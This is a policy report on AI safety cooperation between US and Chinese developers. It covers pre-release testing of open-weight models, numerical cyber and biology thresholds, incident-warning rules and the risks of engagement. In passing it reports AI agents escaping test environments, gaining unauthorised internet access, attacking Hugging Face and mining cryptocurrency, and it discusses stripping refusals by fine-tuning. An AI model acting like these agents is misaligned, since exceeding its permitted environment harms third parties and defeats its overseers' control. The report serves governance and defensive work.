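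IDAIS and Track 2 meetings can help with any of these at an early stage. They are good places to find out whether Chinese experts understand a proposal as intended. Sheehan would put the effort into working-level talks about testing, because he has low expectations of a grand bargain. He admits that explaining how to test for a dangerous capability can also help someone build it, but he thinks the two sides could safely share fairly general information.

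None of these arrangements gives safety teams at US and Chinese companies a direct channel to each other. No such channel between a leading US developer and a Chinese one is publicly known. The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement for sharing information about threats covers only its American members.

The lack of a direct line between companies matters most when a problem is too technical for diplomats to handle well or too minor to reach heads of state. If Moonshot discovered that its agents could trick a widely used testing tool into giving them internet access, OpenAI could use that information the same day. But the flaw would not obviously threaten national security, so the government channel might never carry the warning. If it did, officials could misunderstand the explanation or hold it back, and the engineers would have no easy way to ask follow-up questions.

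A direct line would also bring risks. A Chinese company can't promise to keep a message from its government, and lawyers on both sides would have to approve in advance what staff could send. Some US officials might see the contact as a way for a competitor to learn about American models. These are reasons to begin with a named contact at each company and a short list of permitted subjects, rather than an open-ended exchange between research teams. ByteDance's new safety department would be a natural place to look for a contact. The line could keep working if the government dialogue lapsed again, as long as neither government forbade it.

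## Choosing a request and checking that it is kept

A foreign company that has found a lawful subject and a Chinese contact must then decide what to ask for first. A request is a poor first choice if an honest answer would reveal secrets, or if nobody outside the Chinese company could check that the company had kept its word.

### What rivals can safely work on

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of safety work. They asked whether cooperation in each could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or create an opportunity for harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software. They judged cooperation to be easier on verification research (ways of confirming a claim about a model or a data centre) and shared protocols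 (written procedures such as safety frameworks and incident standards) than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

Evaluation can reveal more than protocols or verification, because a good tester has to draw out a model's best performance. Protocols record what every party already knows, and verification mostly confirms what one party has already claimed. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, is useful in testing, but it also makes models better at many tasks, and some developers have built it into their products.

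Others would start with evaluation. The World Internet Conference report puts coordinated model evaluations first among its areas for joint action, ahead of verification and incident reporting. Zhou Bowen, who chairs China's new working group on AI safety standards, suggested at its first meeting in March 2026 exploring international mutual recognition of test results, according to AI Safety in China. The two camps partly mean different things by evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues worry most about joint tests that give a rival access to models and testing systems, and they see limited risk in writing a benchmark together. The World Internet Conference report calls for comparable results that others can review, which requires much less access.

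Their favourable verdict on verification covers only research on the methods. Using the methods could mean letting inspectors into a data centre, where they might learn about its chips and security systems as well as the fact they came to confirm.

### Seven requests compared

The table ranks possible requests from easiest to hardest, based on how much they expose and how well an outsider can check them. The order is a judgement and does not account for what each request would cost the company commercially.

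| Request | Sensitive information exposed | What counts as compliance | Who can observe it | How long a breach could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Little | A dated document with thresholds and the action each one triggers | Anyone | No time if the document is missing; months if the company ignores it |
| Publish test results at launch | Little, if limited to scores | Results for the named model by launch day | Anyone | No time if results are missing; weeks if they are false and the model is open |
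| Stage the release of open weights | Little | No public weights before the agreed tests and date | Anyone | Hours for early weights; indefinitely if the company skipped the tests |
| Recognise each other's tests | Some | Each side accepts the other's result on an agreed test | The two testers | Until somebody repeats the test, which may be never for a closed model |
| Exchange test methods | Some, or much if they include ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Each side hands over the methods on an agreed list | The participants | Indefinitely, since a company can keep its best method back |
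| Warn of incidents | Much | A notice reaches the agreed contact by the deadline | The company, and the victim if it notices | Months, or indefinitely if no victim notices |
| Limit the pace | Most | No training beyond an agreed limit | Nobody outside the company at present | Until the next model appears, or longer |

The first three requests ask a company to publish something or to wait. They also raise the fewest legal problems, because neither side has to hand anything to the other. Some companies might need to do little new testing to publish results. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capability without disclosing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues.

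Recognition of tests ranks lower because each side would have to trust the other's laboratory. CAICT would be an obvious Chinese partner, and in February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, and a foreign institute couldn't recognise CAICT's results while they are anonymised.

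### Why release is the last chance

A developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights. Until then, it can delay the model, retrain it, offer it only through its own service or cancel it. After publication, it can't recall the copies, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the public weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

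After a company releases a model's weights, it can still promise to report new dangers or publish a corrected version. However, a correction protects only users who install it, and an attacker won't install it. Any promise meant to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation therefore has to take effect before the weights are public.

A promise about training has to take effect even earlier, at a stage outsiders can't see. Checking a limit on training would require knowing how many chips the developer uses (including chips rented abroad), what they are computing, and whether several smaller jobs belong to one large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the problem into three goals: finding the computers, showing that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and showing that a reported evaluation is authentic.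 It uses a limit on computing power as a proxy for a limit on danger, because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to verify a limit on danger itself.

Satellite images can show a large data centre but not which model is being trained inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore combines remote monitoring with inspections of suspected sites and protected channels for whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers harder cases, such as hidden backdoors in chips and whistleblowers whose own state wants to silence them. Verification of this kind would need agreements between governments. Even a modest version would require foreign evaluators to have access to a Chinese developer's training, which none of them now has.

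Public releases are a poor way to check whether a company has paused training. A company that promised to stop for six months could keep training in secret and release the resulting model in the seventh month. Outsiders might become suspicious if the model was much better than the last one, but by then the breach would be at least a month old, and the company could attribute the improvement to a better method.

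### A worked request: test before releasing the weights

Suppose a foreign company or institute asks a Chinese developer to run agreed cyber and biology tests before it releases an open-weight model, and to publish a summary. Zhipu is a natural choice because it has already delayed one model for security work, and its staff helped write a document that recommends such tests.

That document is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Zhipu. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can give green-zone models a full open release, should release yellow-zone models in stages or to approved users, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. These are recommendations to developers in general. The document does not set out Zhipu's own thresholds or commit Zhipu to stopping, so it still falls short of what Zhipu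 promised at Seoul.

#### The wording

A short text could read:

> Before publishing the weights of a flagship model or a smaller version of one, the company will run the annex's cyber and biology tests on those exact weights. It will repeat the tests on a copy whose refusals it has tried to remove. It will publish a summary at least seven days before the weights. If a result exceeds a threshold in the annex, the company will not publish the weights until a new test result falls below that threshold.

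The text names cyber and biology because a promise to test for *anquan* could mean testing political content. It covers smaller versions because they can be dangerous too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which had first appeared under another name. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had this model combine two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and about $20 of computing.

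The duty depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer intended. Zhipu described GLM-5.3's cyber skill as emergent, while Axios reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. Under this text, nobody would have to establish which account is correct to decide whether the duty applies.

The words "those exact weights" are meant to prevent a company from testing one version and publishing another. The summary should include a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who downloads the weights can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the summary.

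The second round of tests follows Tse and colleagues' advice to look at the worst case. Fine-tuning can often remove a model's refusals, so a test with the refusals in place shows only the minimum an attacker could get out of the model.

#### The threshold

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should tie release decisions to concrete, testable criteria. Tse and colleagues instead recommend a holistic judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. Those considerations are sensible, but an outsider can't check a holistic judgement. The annex should therefore set numerical thresholds and leave judgement for deciding what happens after a model crosses one.

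For cyber, the line might be set, as an illustration, at full control of the target in 5% of attempts on the ExploitBench attack test. Anthropic made 410 attempts with GLM-5.3, and the model achieved full control in 50 of them, or 12%, so it would have crossed the line. Kimi K3 would have stayed below the line because it never achieved full control in its tests.

Biology is harder, but one method is to ask how much a new model adds to what people can already download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an American precedent from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before release. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But leading Chinese open models did about as well, so by this method gpt-oss added little risk.

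The method's weakness is that its baseline moves. If each new model may beat the best available one by two points, five releases can raise the level by ten points without any of them failing. The annex therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a human expert's score. The best models in OpenAI's test were already within five points of that score, so current flagships may have passed it. If so, the two sides need a harder test, such as measuring whether people complete a supervised laboratory task better with the model's help. That would cost more and could take months, so a first agreement might set a firm limit for cyber capabilities and a provisional one for biology.

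#### The tester

Zhipu can run the tests itself, but somebody else should repeat at least some of them before release. The worst-case tests need the weights, which Zhipu can give to a Chinese tester without exporting them. Concordia AI has the skill, but it wrote the framework with Zhipu. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a competitor. CAICT is more independent, but it would have to agree to name the model.

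A foreign institute could run the ordinary tests through Zhipu's API at the same time, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 before its weights came out. If the tests are already public, neither side has to share a confidential method.

#### The regulator's consent

Zhipu should consult the authorities before it signs, especially the CAC and the commerce ministry. It could show them the annex and a sample summary that includes scores but leaves out undisclosed flaws and attack code, which Chinese law may forbid it to send abroad.

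The request has a fair chance of being accepted because it resembles the assessment that public AI services already need before launch. Zhang and colleagues point out that the national standard for generative AI already contains quantitative thresholds. AI Safety in China reports that two legal scholars at Tongji University have gone further by proposing a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models.

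An official might still block a summary, so the agreement should let the company instead post one sentence saying that it tested the model and can't publish the result. The foreign side would record this as "withheld", and wouldn't count the promise as either kept or broken. If officials blocked that sentence too, everyone would still see that the summary was missing.

#### Repetition by outsiders

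Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can check the hash and rerun the tests. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 shows that this is useful, but also that scores can be hard to compare. Zhipu's 54.4% on ExploitBench doesn't contradict Anthropic's 12%, because Zhipu's score measures how far the model gets and Anthropic's counts only full success. The summary has to state the number of attempts, time limit, tools and scoring method so that others can compare their results with it.

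Chance also produces differences. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error over n attempts is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 410, this is about 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Two testers who each made 410 attempts would differ by more than about 4.5 points by chance in only one comparison in twenty. Repeated attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the real margin is wider. A difference of three points could easily be chance. If the difference is fifteen points, the foreign side should ask Zhipu for an explanation before it accuses anyone.

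#### A failed test

Zhipu would first postpone releasing the weights and tell the tester. Meanwhile, it could offer the model through its own service, where it can screen requests and close accounts. It would then try to make the model less dangerous. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is quick but easy to undo. Removing hazardous material from the training data lasts much longer, according to the studies that Tse and colleagues review, but it comes too late for a finished model. Some failures would therefore lead Zhipu to keep the weights private.

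*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists what a release committee should weigh, including which users the model would newly enable and what substitutes they already have. Withholding a model delays a criminal who has no good substitute longer than it would delay a state agency that can build its own. This counts in favour of withholding a model that is well ahead of other open models, and against a long delay for one that only matches them.

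The foreign side has duties as well. If it announces every failed test immediately, the next developer will prefer not to test. It could agree to stay silent while Zhipu works on the problem, and to say afterwards only that a test had delayed the release. If Zhipu publishes the weights anyway, everyone will see the breach the same day, and the foreign side should then publish what it knows about the danger, because defenders will need it.

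GLM-5.3 would have met only part of this request. Tse and colleagues present its staged release as an example of good practice, but Zhipu published no biology result. Anthropic later found that it could weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of the model's normal abilities, which a worst-case test before release should have revealed.

### A second request: warn of incidents

A warning is useful while the recipient can still act on it. Two incidents from 2026 show how long it can take.

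| Incident | When it happened | When the report or attribution came | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI attributed it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start, 7 from the end |
| Breach of a Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia received a report on 10 September | 84 days |

OpenAI took seven to nine days to recognise its own agents' work, and Australia had to wait 84 days. Neither period shows how long anyone knew and kept quiet.

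The existing rules that Zhang and colleagues list require much faster reporting, at least on paper. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. But these deadlines usually start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July, it could have complied as late as 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

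A reporting deadline doesn't limit how long a company takes to notice an incident, so the request should cover both noticing and reporting. A developer testing agents would check the agents' outside connections at least once a day, and send a first notice within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that a model had reached somebody else's system. If the daily check works, the longest delay is two days. Hugging Face would have had a warning by 13 July, the last day of the attack, and Australia would have heard by 20 June, 82 days sooner than it did.

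The first notice only has to give the time, the system affected, whether the activity is continuing and what to look for. Within 72 hours, the developer would warn other developers about the weakness in general terms, without including attack code. A full account could follow within 30 days, which is still fairly quick compared with product cycles. Zhipu went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months, so a warning that takes 84 days could arrive after another developer has released its next model with the same fault.

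The two sides also have to agree on what to report. The World Internet Conference report defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, disruption or loss. An agent's escape from its test environment would not count if it caused no harm, although other developers could learn a lot from it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) draws on older notification systems, including those for nuclear accidents and epidemics. Under the International Health Regulations, a country assesses an outbreak using four questions and has to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if the answer to any two is yes.

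A version for AI developers could have three questions. Did the model act outside its permitted environment? Did it affect a system belonging to someone else? Could the same thing happen at other developers? A warning would be required if the answer to at least two was yes. For the attack on Hugging Face, all three answers are yes. For ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency, at least two are. Kimi K3 accessed GitHub from a sandbox that allowed access, so at most one answer is yes and no warning would be required.

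Someone has to receive the warning, and there have to be consequences if it is late. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that established systems outside AI usually have both. The EU's data protection law, for example, has a 72-hour deadline, a named authority and fines. For AI, the survey found that serious-incident reporting was the subject most often without a rule. Of the 105 entries on it, 78 record that no rule exists. Australia has 45 AI provisions of the kinds surveyed, but only two concern serious incidents.

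In an agreement between companies, the recipient of a warning can be a named person with a deputy. Fines are impossible, and cutting off a late reporter from future warnings would make everyone less safe. A milder penalty would be a log, published after 90 days, of when each incident happened and when the warning arrived. The companies should also adopt the EU code's principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A Chinese developer would normally have to tell its own authorities first and might need their permission to tell anyone else. The first agreement should therefore cover only incidents that affect a system in the other country.

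### Signs that engagement is failing

A company can keep signing commitments without producing the documents it promised. The early sign is a deadline that passes without comment, followed by an invitation to sign something new. A foreign partner can respond by asking for one missing document before the next signing ceremony. The partner should also check what a new document commits the company to, since a framework that recommends thresholds to everybody may set none for the company that helped write it.

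Academics can end up taking the place of company staff in safety meetings. The meetings go well and the same professors return each year, but nobody attending could delay a model's release. An organiser can check for this early by asking a specific question about one model, such as which version the developer tested. If the answer has to come through a university, or never comes, the company is not really taking part.

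One side may use the talks to gain technology by gradually shifting its questions from results to training methods, hardware and ways of drawing out a model's abilities, or by requesting many more of the model's answers than a test needs. A written list of subjects makes the shift in questions easier to see.

The Chinese side has the opposite worry, that safety talks are a way to contain China. Yuyuantantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, has said so openly, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Americans sometimes give China reason to worry. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended dialogue in July 2026 on the grounds that it shows Washington how China is progressing. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit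 it" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A former official does not speak for the government, but Chinese participants read such remarks too. Requests that apply only to Chinese companies, and safety proposals that arrive together with new chip controls, are other signs of containment.

One incident can end communication between the two sides, but usually a meeting is first postponed without a new date, a familiar counterpart stops replying, or lawyers start approving every message. The two sides can agree beforehand to keep the incident contact available even if everything else is suspended, since they will need it most during a dispute.

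### The case that engagement does harm

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of cooperation, from which sceptics can draw most of their case. First, safety research can make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, improved both safety and performance. Second, a Chinese company that is behind could gain more from shared work than a US company would. Third, tests for cyberattacks or weapons can reveal what a government knows and fears. Fourth, a hostile partner could hide a backdoor in a joint system.

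Another objection, a political one, is that a weak agreement may persuade the public that somebody has dealt with the problem, and that the side that keeps its promises falls behind the side that doesn't. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has a related fear about the official talks. He supports dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

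The best reply is that these dangers depend on the request. A Chinese company learns nothing from a US competitor by publishing its own test results or waiting two weeks before releasing weights. Even deliberate sharing can benefit the side that is ahead. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safer Soviet weapons also made Americans safer, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A warning about a faulty test environment can likewise help both sides without revealing secrets.

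Refusing contact also has drawbacks. Chinese open models run on computers in the United States and Europe whether or not anyone talks to their developers. In the Korea Times column, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion argues that the aim should be enough visibility into each other's fears and precautions that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. The two sides can have this visibility without trusting each other, and published results provide some of it.

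The sceptics' objections are stronger for the requests lower down the table. Exchanging methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help a rival or an attacker, so a careful company would leave them out. A pause that nobody can verify would benefit whoever cheated. But a foreign company can accept both objections and still ask for published tests and a delay before dangerous weights go online. The false-assurance objection applies even to those requests, because a tidy summary can conceal a weak test, but it is much weaker when the promise includes a number and outsiders can rerun the test.
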